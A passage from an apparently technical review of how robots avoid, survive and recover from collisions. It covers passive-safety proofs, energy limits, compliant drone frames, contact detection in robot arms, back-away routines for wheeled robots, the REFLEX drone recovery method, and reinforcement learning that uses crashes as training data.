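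Researchers therefore use a weaker guarantee called passive safety, which requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens. The robot has to avoid a smaller set of states, called braking inevitable collision states, in which it would hit something before it could stop.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved passive safety for a wide class of controllers. Their robot moves at speed *v*, brakes at *b* or more, accelerates at *A* or less and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. Obstacles can move in any direction at speeds up to *V*. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance from every obstacle exceeds

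*v*²/(2*b*) + *V* · *v*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1) · (*A* · ε²/2 + ε · (*v* + *V*)).

Otherwise it brakes. The first term is the robot's own stopping distance. The second is how far an obstacle can approach during the *v*/*b* seconds the robot takes to brake. The third allows for the robot speeding up and the obstacle approaching before the next decision, and for the extra braking that follows. With *v*, *V*, *A* and *b* all equal to 1 in metres and seconds and ε = 0.05, the terms are 0.5, 1 and 0.2 m, so the robot needs about 1.7 m.

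The proof works like the one for shields. The robot starts at rest, and whenever it meets the condition, it can still brake safely after its next decision, so it always has a safe way to stop. Mitsch and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They left the speeds and braking power as symbols, so the result applies to any values a designer chooses.

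They also proved two related guarantees. Static safety means the robot never hits anything, provided no obstacle moves, so the terms with *V* disappear. Passive friendly safety means the robot stops and leaves others enough room to stop. It adds τ · *V* + *V*²/(2*b*<sub>o</sub>) to the distance, where τ is the other party's reaction time and *b*<sub>o</sub> is how hard they can brake. For someone pushing a loaded trolley at 1 m/s, who reacts in half a second and slows by 1 m/s every second, this adds a metre.

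| Guarantee | What the robot must know about others | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Top speed with 1.25 m of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | 0.60 m | 1.48 m/s |
| Passive safety | Their highest speed | 1.70 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Passive friendly safety | Their highest speed, reaction time and braking | 2.70 m | 0.13 m/s |

The last row shows why few designers would insist on passive friendly safety in a narrow corridor. The robot would have to move very slowly. It also couldn't go through an ordinary doorway if someone with a trolley might be standing beside the doorway, because the robot has to stay a metre away from them even when it is stationary.

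Passive safety is more practical. Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues solved the condition for *v* so that their robot, a four-wheeled Pioneer P3-AT, can calculate its highest safe speed from the distance to the nearest obstacle. With some of their example values (braking at 0.3 m/s² and obstacles moving at up to 0.75 m/s), the robot may travel at up to about 0.38 m/s when the nearest obstacle is 2 m away.

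But passive safety is a poor measure of survivability. It ensures that the robot contributes no kinetic energy, but the other party may still bring a lot. A 75 kg person walking into a stationary robot at 1 m/s carries 37.5 J, and a cyclist carries far more. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a passively safe robot may stop where others can't avoid it. A robot that brakes to a halt just in front of a cyclist is still passively safe, even if the cyclist is badly hurt. The driverless taxi in Santa Monica violated passive safety because it was still moving at up to 6 mph when it hit the child, but the child had minor injuries.

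The guarantee also depends on *V*. If the designer has allowed for people walking at 1 m/s and a child runs up at 3 m/s, the robot may still be moving on contact. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor that compares the robot's measurements with the model and brakes when they don't match. Braking is sensible in that case, but the proof no longer ensures that the robot will stop in time.

### A guarantee that the blow will be weak

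A robot can also keep moving among people under a limit on its energy. One way to enforce the limit is an energy tank, a running account in the robot's software. The designer sets a fixed starting amount of energy, the controller draws on it whenever it drives the motors, and the robot can't push any further once the tank is empty. A trapped hand can store 0.52 J before the force reaches 280 N. With 0.52 J in the tank at the start, the 10 kg robot could reach at most 0.32 m/s on level ground if nobody pushes it.

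An energy limit suits robots that learn because it doesn't depend on what the learner tries. Zanella and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning agent that learned its task while staying below a chosen energy level, and note that the energy tank can enforce such a level both during and after training. The guarantee doesn't require predicting where people will be, but it does require that contact at the chosen energy be survivable.

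It is hard to choose how much energy to put in a robot's energy tank, because with too little the robot stops before it finishes its task, and with too much the tank never runs low enough to restrain it. Engineers often use tanks to prove passivity, which roughly means that the robot can't generate unlimited energy by itself. Zanella and colleagues warn against confusing passivity with safety, because a passive robot with a lot of stored energy can still release it dangerously fast. Some newer methods therefore also limit power, the rate at which the energy flows.

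### Robots that survive their own crashes

The spring model also applies to damage to the robot. A drone that flies into a concrete wall absorbs nearly all of its energy itself, because the wall doesn't move or yield.

Liu and Karydis flew quadrotors (drones with four propellers) into a wall at 3.5 m/s. According to the summary in *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026), a drone with a rigid frame recovered in none of the trials, while one with a compliant frame recovered in all of them. Both used the same controller and recovery strategy, so the difference came from the body. The compliant drone had flexible arms with shock absorbers, and it sensed the contact from how its arms bent.

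Hermeler and colleagues used a drone with a ring-shaped glass-fibre frame about 1,000 times as compliant as a rigid one. In the spring model, that would reduce the peak force by a factor of about 32 and lengthen the impact by the same factor, provided the frame has room to deform. The drone weighs 0.371 kg and has about 4.6 J of kinetic energy at 5 m/s. The original version of this design survived frontal impacts at 4.5 m/s without damage.

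A drone that is undamaged by an impact can still crash afterward. With its standard autopilot, the soft drone regained controlled flight after only 1 of 14 impacts at about 5 m/s, but it recovered from 19 of 22 with a flight controller trained for the purpose. Hermeler and colleagues also describe another group's vehicle, built from rods and cables, which survived a wall impact at 7.8 m/s but had to land and turn itself upright before it could take off again. In the terms used here, that collision was survivable, but the vehicle could recover from it only if it had somewhere to land.

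A frame that protects the drone doesn't necessarily protect a bystander. The frame softens the blow only if it is the part that hits the person, and the spinning propellers can still injure them. An inspection drone in an empty tunnel can reasonably rely on its frame to survive hitting the walls, but that doesn't show that the same drone can safely hit a person.

### What a count of collisions leaves out

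*Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (Zhou, Qi and colleagues, 2023) defines a collision as any overlap between the areas occupied by the robot and a pedestrian. This is enough for planning a path that avoids everyone. But a training log that used the same definition would count a robot brushing a coat sleeve at 0.2 m/s and a robot hitting a kneeling child's head at 2 m/s as one collision each.

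Simply counting collisions would be useless for some tasks, because the robot has to touch things to do them. In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to find its way through a maze without a camera, as it might when laying cable inside a wall. The arm has to touch the walls to locate them, so contact counts as a violation only when its force exceeds a threshold. The method builds on *Recovery RL* but also lets the learner choose the arm's stiffness, between 300 and 1,000 N/m. A single threshold works here because the arm touches only the maze, but it wouldn't be suitable if the arm might also touch a person's hand.

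The details that a collision count leaves out matter most when a designer gives a learner a collision budget, a fixed number of collisions after which the episode ends. With a budget of ten, one robot can end its episode by gently bumping a padded wall ten times, while another can crush a trapped hand in its first collision and continue. To distinguish these cases, the log would have to record the relative speed, the peak force and its duration, who or what the robot hit, and whether they could move away.

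A force recorded in simulation also needs checking, because it depends on the contact stiffness the programmer chose. In the spring model, simulating an object at a quarter of its real stiffness halves the peak force, so the simulator would record a 400 N impact as 200 N.

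## What should a robot do after it has hit something?

After a robot survives a collision, its motors may still be pressing it against whatever it hit. It has to detect and locate the contact, stop or give way, and move clear. It then has to check that its sensor readings and position estimate are still valid before it resumes its task or calls for help. In *Robot Collisions*, a survey of methods for robot arms, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) divide the process into similar phases. They point out that a robot can detect and measure a contact in the same way whatever the circumstances, but that the right reaction depends on what it hit and what it was doing.

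### Detecting and locating the contact

The simplest detector is a bumper with a switch behind it, which works well for a low robot that mostly drives forwards. But a robot arm can hit someone with any part of its length. Engineers can cover it in touch-sensitive skin, but Haddadin and colleagues consider it more practical and reliable to use the sensors already in its joints. Their preferred method, the momentum observer, compares the arm's actual momentum with the momentum its motors should have produced.

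For a single joint, the momentum *p* is the arm's moment of inertia multiplied by its speed of rotation. The motor torque τ<sub>motor</sub> changes it, and so does a term β, which covers gravity and, in an arm with several joints, the effects of the joints' motion on one another. An outside force adds an unknown torque τ<sub>ext</sub>, so the momentum changes at the rate τ<sub>motor</sub> − β + τ<sub>ext</sub>. The observer computes

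*r*(*t*) = *K* · (*p*(*t*) − *p*(0) − ∫(τ<sub>motor</sub> − β + *r*) d*s*),

where the integral runs from 0 to *t* and *K* is a constant chosen by the designer. Differentiating this and substituting the true rate of change of *p* leaves

d*r*/d*t* = *K* · (τ<sub>ext</sub> − *r*).

The signal *r* therefore follows the outside torque with a delay of about 1/*K*, although no sensor measures that torque.

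If someone's shoulder pushes on the arm with 50 N, half a metre from the joint, the outside torque is 25 N·m. With *K* = 100 per second, *r* passes a threshold of 10 N·m after about 5 milliseconds. With *K* = 50, this takes about 10 milliseconds, but the signal contains less noise.

The observer needs only position, speed and motor torque. A more direct calculation would use acceleration, but differentiating the measured position twice to get it amplifies the noise. Monitoring the arm's energy is simpler, but it misses a sudden blow to an arm at rest and any force at right angles to the motion.

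In practice *r* is never exactly zero, because of friction and errors in the model of the arm. Haddadin and colleagues suggest running the arm without contact, recording the largest value of *r*, and adding a margin to set the detection threshold. This prevents most false alarms, but the arm may miss light contacts and detect soft ones late. Since model errors mostly change slowly and hard knocks change *r* quickly, a designer can filter out the slow part and lower the threshold. But gradually squeezing a person also changes *r* slowly, so the robot has to monitor the unfiltered signal as well.

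The same signals help locate the contact. A force on one link of an arm produces torque in the joints between that link and the base, but none in the joints further out. If joints 1 to 4 of a seven-jointed arm show an outside torque and joints 5 to 7 don't, the contact is on the fourth link. This assumes a single contact and a force that turns the joints. A push aimed straight at a joint's axis, for example, produces no torque in that joint.

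Locating a contact is harder on a parallel robot, in which several legs hold up one platform, because a force on one leg also affects the others. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) describes a neural network that correctly identified which part of the robot had been hit in 84 percent of real-world tests. A second step estimated the contact's position to within 3 cm and its force to within 4 N after 50 milliseconds.

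### Stop, go limp or pull back

Once an arm has detected a collision, it can stop where it is, go limp or pull back from the force it has measured. When it goes limp, its motors carry only its own weight, so anyone can push it aside. *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008) compared these reactions on a 14 kg arm with a torque sensor in every joint. The arm registered a collision when the estimated outside torque exceeded 10 percent of a joint's maximum, or 5 percent after filtering out slow changes.

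For a repeatable comparison, the robot arm hit a sled on a spring, which roughly imitated a human arm, at 0.4 m/s. The force peaked and fell again in less than 25 milliseconds. None of the robot's reactions reduced that first peak, but their effects differed afterward.

| Reaction | After the first peak |
|---|---|
| Stop | The arm lost contact quickly and moved no more than about 12 mm, but the sled bounced back into it |
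| Pull back | The arm got away from the force fastest over the first 200 milliseconds, but the sled also bounced back, and a weak force lingered |
| Go limp | The arm moved further and gently compressed the spring again, and the force reached zero within 400 milliseconds |

Haddadin and colleagues recommend that the robot pull back first and then go limp, which combines the quick withdrawal with the gentler ending. They also tried having the controller make the limp arm feel lighter than it was, but this made little difference.

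In tests with a person, the reaction also reduced the peak force on the chest. The person stood relaxed and couldn't see the robot arm coming. In the chest test reported in detail, the robot arm moved at 0.7 m/s and detected the contact within about 14 milliseconds. Whether it stopped or went limp, the force stayed below about 75 N and was gone within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded the 150 N limit proposed in the industrial standard of the time. The chest is soft and the upper body is heavy, so the force built up slowly enough for the robot to respond. When the robot hit a person's outstretched arm at 1.5 m/s, it reacted too late to reduce the first peak in force but ended the push that followed.

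A hard blow to the head lasts only 4 to 10 milliseconds, too short for the motors to take the energy out of the arm. Reacting does help when the robot would otherwise keep pushing after the blow. In a test with a crash-test dummy at 0.2 m/s, an arm without collision detection went on bending the dummy's neck after the impact, and the force kept rising. An arm that went limp avoided most of this further bending and force. Going limp also protected the robot by reducing the peak torque in its joints during a 2 m/s impact with the dummy's chest.

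Pulling back is worse than stopping if the arm moves towards another person or closes a gap around someone's hand. For example, the robot's elbow has to open to release a hand caught in its bend, but retreating from a force elsewhere on the arm might close it. An arm that stops and stiffly holds its position, however, can keep a trapped hand pressed against a table. Going limp lets the person push the arm away, provided the controller accounts for the weight of whatever the arm is carrying. If it doesn't account for a 2 kg drill in the gripper, the limp arm will sink under about 20 N of extra weight, possibly onto the person.

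The arm is more likely to have free space if it retraces the path it has just followed. Haddadin and colleagues programmed this by adjusting the clock that sets the arm's progress along its planned path. A light push against the motion slows the clock, a stronger one stops it, and a still stronger one runs it backwards, so the arm returns the way it came. If the force exceeds a further threshold, the arm treats the contact as a collision and switches to one of the other reactions, such as going limp. This lets people guide the arm by hand without triggering an emergency response each time.

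### Backing away on wheels

A wheeled robot usually has to move clear of whatever it hit before it can steer around it. *SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple routine for this, used on robots that gathered data on how people move around them. The robots drove about 58 km through university buildings in 75 hours and had more than 4,000 encounters with people. For half of the data, a policy deliberately steered them close to people. Each robot was a Roomba base with cameras, a laser scanner and a bumper with left and right sensors.

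When the bumper registers a collision, the robot reverses about 0.5 m and turns about 45° on the spot, away from the side that was hit. Hirose and colleagues describe the retreat as following the normal, the line perpendicular to the surface at the point of contact. A Roomba can't move sideways, so reversing follows that line only after a head-on collision.

The distances suit a small obstacle. If a robot with a radius of 0.25 m hits a table leg head-on, its centre is 0.75 m from the leg after it reverses. Once it has turned and driven forward, its centre passes 0.53 m from the leg, which leaves a gap of 0.28 m. If it hits a long wall instead, it will hit the wall again after another 0.7 m unless its navigation steers it away. The second collision is at an angle, on the same side of the bumper, and another 45° turn leaves the robot facing along the wall. In a tight corner the routine can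 fail, because the robot turns away from one wall and into the other, then back again.

Hirose and colleagues report that the robot recovered on its own from 70 percent of simple collisions with obstacles its camera handled badly, such as glass or objects lower than the camera. The rate for all collisions was presumably lower, since the robot sometimes got trapped between several obstacles or caught its wheels on an air vent.

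Another routine avoids reversing. In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) trained a small Turtlebot to drive around a large object in an arena. When its laser scanner detected a collision, the robot paused training and turned until the nearest obstacle was behind it, so that it could drive off forwards. This suits a round robot, which covers no new floor when it turns on the spot. A rectangular robot 60 cm long and 40 cm wide has corners 36 cm from its centre, but its front is only 30 cm away. If its front is flat against a wall, it has to back up at least 6 cm before it can turn fully, and its corners then swing out 16 cm beyond its sides.

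Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, instead tries a series of recovery actions, attempting to navigate again after each. According to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, the four default actions are clearing obstacles from the robot's maps, spinning, waiting and backing up. Alliander, a Dutch energy network company, has published a version in which the robot spins 90°, waits 5 seconds and reverses 0.30 m at 0.15 m/s.

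These actions start when the robot fails to plan or follow a path, which can happen without contact. Nav2's *Navigate Through Poses* explains that recovery gives temporary problems, such as a crowd or a sensor failure, time to pass. The order suits that purpose because if a map still shows a person who has walked away, clearing it solves the problem without moving the robot.

After a collision, the same order could be harmful. Clearing the maps doesn't free someone the robot is pressing against, and spinning could drag a corner of the robot across their leg. If the robot has hit a glass door, its bumper may be the only sensor that has detected it, so the robot should add the door to its map. Otherwise it may plan the same route again. A designer who uses Nav2's sequence on a robot with a bumper would therefore do better to add a separate response to contact that runs first, and to keep a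 record of contacts that the clearing step doesn't erase.

### Is the space behind the robot free?

Reversing without looking is based on the expectation that the floor behind the robot is clear because the robot has just driven over it. That is good evidence that no wall or cupboard is there, but weaker evidence that no person is. At 0.3 m/s, the speed at which Hirose and colleagues simulated their robot among pedestrians, the robot takes 1.7 seconds to cover the last half metre before the collision and another 1.7 seconds to reverse over it. A person following it down a corridor at 1 m/s would cover more than 3 m in that time and could easily have stepped into the space.

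The robots in *SACSoN* carried a spherical camera, which Hirose and colleagues used to track people behind the robots. Their description of the recovery routine doesn't mention checking that camera before reversing. If a robot backed into someone, a front bumper wouldn't detect the contact, and the robot could keep pushing.

With rear sensing, a designer can apply the same rules in reverse as in forward travel. Suppose people walk at up to 1 m/s, and the robot brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s² and makes 20 decisions a second. The passive safety condition of Mitsch and colleagues ensures that the robot has stopped before any contact. To meet it, the robot needs about 0.48 m of clearance to reverse at 0.3 m/s, but only 0.22 m at 0.1 m/s. If someone is standing 0.3 m behind it, the robot can therefore creep backwards a little or wait for them to move.

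If a robot has just driven along a path, that path is free of fixed obstacles, including glass. Rear sensing can detect people who have arrived since, but it doesn't replace this evidence, because a camera that missed a glass door in front of the robot could miss one behind it too. The evidence helps only if the robot goes back the way it came. If a robot running Alliander's sequence spins 90° and then reverses without driving in between, it backs onto floor that was beside it before the spin.

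If the robot has touched someone who is free to step away, stopping is usually better than reversing into unseen space. Hirose and colleagues took this approach in their tests of the finished navigation policy, asking the person to move away after a collision before letting the robot continue. Someone pinned against a wall can't step away, so the robot has to release them, preferably by moving back slowly while checking the space behind it. If the person is underneath the robot, moving at all can be the worst choice, as when a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

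### A drone that has lost track of its own speed

A drone can't stop and wait after a collision, because it will fall unless it keeps flying. To retreat under control, it also needs an accurate estimate of its speed, and a hard impact can make that estimate badly wrong. Hermeler and colleagues studied this by flying their soft-framed drone into a wall.

The drone's standard autopilot, an open-source program called PX4, estimates velocity by adding up accelerations from the drone's inertial sensors many times a second and correcting the result with less frequent outside measurements. In these experiments, the outside measurements came from motion capture, which uses cameras around the room to track markers on the drone. PX4 rejects an outside measurement that differs too much from its estimate, since such a measurement is normally a glitch.

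In a 5 m/s collision, the drone's deceleration peaked at about 31 g, but its accelerometer can measure only up to 16 g. The accelerometer hit that limit in short bursts over about 60 milliseconds. In one typical trial, the drone bounced back at more than 4 m/s while PX4 estimated a speed near zero. If the estimate was accurate before the impact, PX4 registered only about 5 m/s of a velocity change of about 9 m/s. The cameras measured the true velocity, but PX4 rejected the measurement because it was too far from the estimate.

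The controller then acted on the wrong estimate. It was set to retreat to a point 3 m from the wall, but it steered as if the drone were almost stationary when the drone was already flying backwards fast. In all 14 trials at this speed, PX4 rejected the correct measurements for at least a second. Ten of the drones ended up in a safety net 7.5 m from the wall. The only one that recovered did so after drifting 6 m from the wall.

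Accepting larger differences wouldn't have solved the problem. The threshold would typically have had to be 3.4 times as high, and in some cases ten times. At such settings PX4 would also accept real camera glitches, which could shift its position estimate by metres in normal flight. In two trials PX4 accepted the measurements after the bounce, but it corrected the estimate too gradually for the drone to recover.

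Hermeler and colleagues' recovery mode, REFLEX, takes over at impact and at first ignores position and velocity. A small neural network keeps the drone level using the accelerometer, the gyroscope (which measures rotation), the estimated direction of gravity and its own previous command. The impact affected these signals much less than position and velocity. The gyroscope was out of range for only about 10 milliseconds, and the median error in the estimated direction of gravity was 5° during the first second. The network sets the total thrust and the three rotation speeds 100 times a second. It is recurrent, so it can use the recent sequence of readings as well as the latest one. With 6,916 parameters, it fits on the drone's flight controller.

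The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for bringing the drone to a level, slow hover. Because simulating the impact of a soft frame is difficult, Hermeler and colleagues crashed the real drone 47 times and recorded 1,306 states of its motion shortly after impact. Seventy percent of the training episodes started from one of these states, and the rest from artificial states that included more extreme tilts and spins. The method therefore requires a drone that can survive dozens of collisions before it has learned to recover from them.

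After 0.3 seconds, while the network is still flying the drone, REFLEX restarts PX4's estimate by replacing the velocity, height and horizontal position in a single step with the latest values from the cameras. It does not reset the tilt estimate, because the network needs an uninterrupted signal for the direction of gravity.

REFLEX then checks whether PX4 can safely take over again. The restart must be complete, the velocity estimate must be valid and close enough to the cameras' measurements, the tilt must be below 20°, and the drone must not be rotating too fast. These conditions must hold continuously for a tenth of a second. If they don't within 1.5 seconds of the start, REFLEX hands over to a fallback mode anyway, so a handover doesn't always mean the drone passed the check.

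In Hermeler and colleagues' tests, the drone recovered from 19 of 22 impacts at 5 m/s with REFLEX and from 1 of 14 without it. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. They counted the drone as recovered only if it reached its retreat point within 10 seconds of the impact and stayed there for one second. REFLEX typically handed back control after 0.74 seconds, and the drone settled after 2.5 seconds. The last 15 recoveries happened in a single flight, without a landing or repair. At about 3 m/s, REFLEX recovered from 9 of 11 impacts and the standard autopilot from 10 of 15, a gap that chance could easily explain.

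All three failures at 5 m/s came after the handover, although the drone had passed REFLEX's check. In one, PX4 had already started rejecting the cameras' measurements again, and a pilot had to intervene. The check allows a velocity discrepancy up to 2.5 times PX4's own limit, so a drone can pass while PX4 is still rejecting data. In another, PX4 switched to a second estimate that had the direction of motion wrong, so the command to retreat drove the drone back towards the wall. In the third, the drone was climbing at 2.5 m/s while PX4 estimated a slight descent. Hermeler and colleagues conclude that the checks should continue after the handover and should cover vertical motion better.

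Earlier drones recovered by themselves from wall collisions at 2.0, 2.58, 3.5 and 3.7 m/s, according to Hermeler and colleagues' review. The 3.7 m/s drone used contact sensors and a model of the impact to predict its velocity after the bounce, so it could update its estimate at once. REFLEX also recovered from two impacts at just over 6 m/s in a separate flight, but two attempts are too few to judge how reliable it would be at that speed.

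The experiments leave out some problems a drone would face outside the laboratory. The drone always hit a flat, rigid indoor wall nearly head-on, tilted forward by less than about 15° because it tended to flip over above 20°. It didn't have to detect the collision, since the camera system triggered recovery when the drone reached a set position. The cameras also supplied the velocity for the restart and for the check before the handover. Without an outside source, REFLEX would set the velocity to zero and mark its zero as uncertain, but zero is close to the wrong value PX4 had after the impact. The space behind the drone was clear, and the 15 consecutive recoveries needed a region of about 2.2 by 1.4 by 1.5 m before PX4 took over. In one of them, the drone came within 0.3 m of the floor.

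Hermeler and colleagues also didn't compare the neural network with a conventional controller that used the same restart and check. The results therefore support the procedure as a whole on a drone with a soft frame, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

### Carrying on or calling for help

After a robot has moved clear, it has to decide whether to resume its task. Resuming works if the obstacle has gone or the robot now knows to avoid it. A camera-guided robot that has backed away from a glass door may drive into it again if its goal is on the other side. In their survey, Haddadin and colleagues describe this decision as a relatively open problem, because the robot needs to understand its surroundings and its task as well as control its motors. For example, a person who pushes an arm away might want it to stop, or might be starting to guide it by hand.

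Repeating a recovery routine soon stops being useful because the attempts aren't independent. A robot with a wheel stuck in an air vent will probably fail the third time for the same reason as the first. If the attempts were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of success, three would free the robot 97 percent of the time. Each further attempt can also cause another collision, so a limit of two or three seems sensible for a robot working near people. Nav2's *Navigate To Pose* lets designers have the software retry a task several times before it reports failure.

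When a robot in *SACSoN* couldn't free itself, it sent a message to an operator, who drove it out over the internet. Over five days in which the robot retrained on each day's data, its calls for help fell by 95.5 percent, to an average of 0.18 per ten minutes of driving, or about one an hour. The recovery routine stayed the same, so the improvement came from a better navigation policy.

Remote help works for a robot that can safely stay still until someone answers, as long as its connection and cameras still work after the collision. But a robot pinning someone against a wall has to release them before anyone replies, and a drone has even less time. In the failed recovery where the pilot took over, the pilot was already watching the flight.

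## What do robots gain from being allowed to crash while they learn?

A robot that can free itself after a collision can use the collision as data. A log of careful driving contains few examples of what comes just before a crash, so a robot trained on it has to guess where the danger begins. A robot that may crash also gets more practice in difficult places and can try settings that a cautious method would never reach. It can gain these benefits even if it can't avoid collisions, as long as the collisions are survivable and it can make up for the lost time.

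### Thousands of deliberate crashes

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby quadrotor, fitted with a hull to protect its rotors. The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until its accelerometer registered an impact. It then used an extra camera to find its way back to its starting point and picked another direction. It repeated this until it had a collision it couldn't recover from. Over 40 hours of flight in 20 indoor environments, the drone had 11,500 collisions, about one every 12.5 seconds.

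Gandhi and colleagues used the timing of each crash to label the images from that flight. Images from the start of the flight, far from the obstacle, became examples of when to carry on, and images from just before the impact became examples of when not to. The team ignored the images in between, much as Meng and colleagues later did with falls. A neural network learned to judge from one image whether to fly straight ahead. To steer, the drone ran the network on the whole image and on its left and right parts, and turned towards the side that looked more open. The plan also included a second round of data collection, in which the drone flew with the learned policy and crashed only where that policy still failed.

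In six test locations, two of which were also in the training data, the drone flew an average of 22 to 115 m before a collision. With a method that estimated depth from a single image, it flew 3 to 26 m. People steering by the drone's camera averaged 69 to 120 m, but the trained drone flew farther than they did in a hallway, with and without chairs. A drone can therefore learn a useful policy from crash data. But none of the methods in the comparison learned from an equal amount of crash-free flight, so the results don't show how much the crashes contributed. The trained drone still hit something every 47 to 210 seconds on average.

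Gandhi and colleagues say the cost of a catastrophic failure is negligible because hulls are cheap and easy to replace. This is a reasonable claim for a light drone hitting furniture.

### Slow collisions first

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tried to keep early collisions slow. Their robot compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the lowest

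cost = task cost + *P* · λ<sub>coll</sub> · *v*²,

where *v* is the speed, λ<sub>coll</sub> is a weight chosen by the designer and *P* is a pessimistic estimate of the probability of a collision. The *v*² makes the cost of a collision grow in proportion to the robot's kinetic energy.

To get *P*, they trained several neural networks on different random samples of the robot's experience, and also switched off random parts of each network when making predictions. The predictions agree in familiar surroundings and differ in unfamiliar ones. If *m* is the mean of the networks' raw outputs and *s* their standard deviation, then

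*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*m* + λ<sub>std</sub> · *s*)</sup>),

where a larger λ<sub>std</sub> means more caution.

Suppose *m* = −3, which on its own means a collision probability of about 5 percent. With λ<sub>std</sub> = 1, *P* is 6 percent in a familiar place where *s* = 0.2 and 38 percent in an unfamiliar one where *s* = 2.5. If the task cost is the shortfall from a target speed of 1.2 m/s, λ<sub>coll</sub> is 5 and *P* is the same at every speed, the robot drives at 1.2 m/s in the familiar place and at 0.26 m/s in the unfamiliar one. At the lower speed, it has about a twentieth of the kinetic energy it would have at the target speed if it hits something.

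The uncertainty term was tested on a small remote-controlled car that had contact switches on its front and could hit obstacles at full speed. Each experiment gave the car about 15 minutes of driving. The version with the term had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than the version without it. At the end of training, both versions finished almost 70 percent of their runs without a collision. This is weak evidence of a small benefit, because each version completed only two experiments.

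With the uncertainty term, the real drone in the same work had substantially fewer collisions over five experiments, especially fast ones, but it also flew more slowly than intended. A human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each intervention as a collision. The drone survived because of the pilot, so the experiments don't show that it would have survived slow collisions.

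In simulations by Kahn and colleagues, raising the collision weight λ<sub>coll</sub> without the uncertainty term did not reduce the number of crashes. This is probably because an inexperienced network can be confidently wrong. If it predicts a collision probability of almost zero, even a large weight gives a small cost. Replacing the uncertainty with a constant reduced crashes only when the constant was so large that the drone performed much worse.

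A person returned the car to its starting position after every run. In two later systems, BADGR and FastRLAP, the vehicles free themselves after a collision and continue, so they need less human help. Some researchers still crash real machines to get data, as Hermeler and colleagues did with their soft-framed drone. But a simulator can supply far more collisions, and two navigation studies from 2026 used only simulated collisions during training.

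### A second chance in the same place

Most simulated robots that learn to navigate restart from a new position after every collision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, point out that this removes the robot from a difficult place just when it has the most to learn there. They gave the robot a collision budget, *K*. After each collision before the *K*th, the robot stays where it is, with the same goal and obstacles. The *K*th collision, reaching the goal, or running out of time triggers a global reset, which puts the robot in a new random scenario.

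The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision, and otherwise a small reward for getting closer to the goal. The learning algorithm estimates how good an action is by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. If it did this after a collision, it could underestimate the harm. Suppose a robot hits a chair and ends up near the goal, in a state worth 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the action would be worth −10 + 0.99 × 8, or about −2.

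Wang and colleagues prevent this by storing every collision as if it had ended the episode, which they call local termination. The value of the collision is then −10 whatever the robot achieves afterwards. If the next action causes another collision, the algorithm stores it in the same way. If the next action gets the robot clear, the algorithm leaves that step out of its memory and then resumes normal storage. Because the robot never learns from the step that got it out of contact, the method doesn't train a recovery behaviour. It uses the time after a collision only to gather more experience of avoiding obstacles.

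Each version was trained with ten random seeds for 50,000 steps and tested on 50 navigation tasks, in which any collision counted as a failure.

| Training rule | Success in the training map | Success in an unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| Reset after every collision | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Reset after the second collision | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Reset after the second collision, similar collisions filtered out | 0.96 | 0.81 |

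In the unseen map, the second chance gave the robot about three more successes in 50 tasks. The gain in training speed was clearer. With *K* = 2, the robot needed at least 36.7 percent fewer training steps to reach success rates of 50, 70 and 80 percent. All versions trained for the same number of steps, so the usual rule might catch up with longer training.

The advantage shrank as the budget *K* increased, and with *K* = 50 the robot did worse than under the usual rule throughout training. A robot stuck against an obstacle tends to repeat the same action, which fills the memory with nearly identical failures. The filter in the last row of the table stores a collision only if the robot's heading has changed by at least 3° since the previous one. With this filter, final success depended much less on *K*, but the robot still had 5,587 collisions during training with *K* = 50, compared with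 231 with *K* = 2. The filter discarded 94 percent of the 5,587 collisions, so a real robot would have suffered thousands of impacts from which it learned almost nothing.

In these experiments, the simulator calculates the robot's position after each contact. Wang and colleagues use no recovery controller and nobody frees the robot, so the policy picks its next action from the new position. A real robot might still be pressing against the obstacle, or have lost track of its position, and would then need something like the back-away routines described earlier. Wang and colleagues used real robots only to test finished policies. Two wheeled robots and a four-legged one reached their goals in four cluttered scenes with the *K* = 2 policy, but collided or got stuck with the policy trained under the usual rule. These tests show that the policies can transfer to real robots, but not that a real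 robot could train this way.

### Starting again from before the crash

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *SEA-Nav*, which trains a simulated four-legged robot to cross rooms full of obstacles. The simulator records the robot's last two seconds. After a collision, it can restore the robot to its position and speed from about two seconds earlier, so that the robot can try again to avoid the obstacle.

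The simulator restores the earlier state after only some collisions. At the start of training, a collision ends the episode with a probability of 10 percent, which rises to 50 percent as the robot gets better at reaching its goals. Chen and colleagues raise the probability because they want the robot to explore freely at first and concentrate on avoidance later. When a collision ends the episode, the simulator restores the earlier state with a probability of 80 percent, so at most about 8 percent of collisions lead to a second attempt at first, and about 40 percent later. After the other collisions, the robot either carries on or starts again from the beginning.

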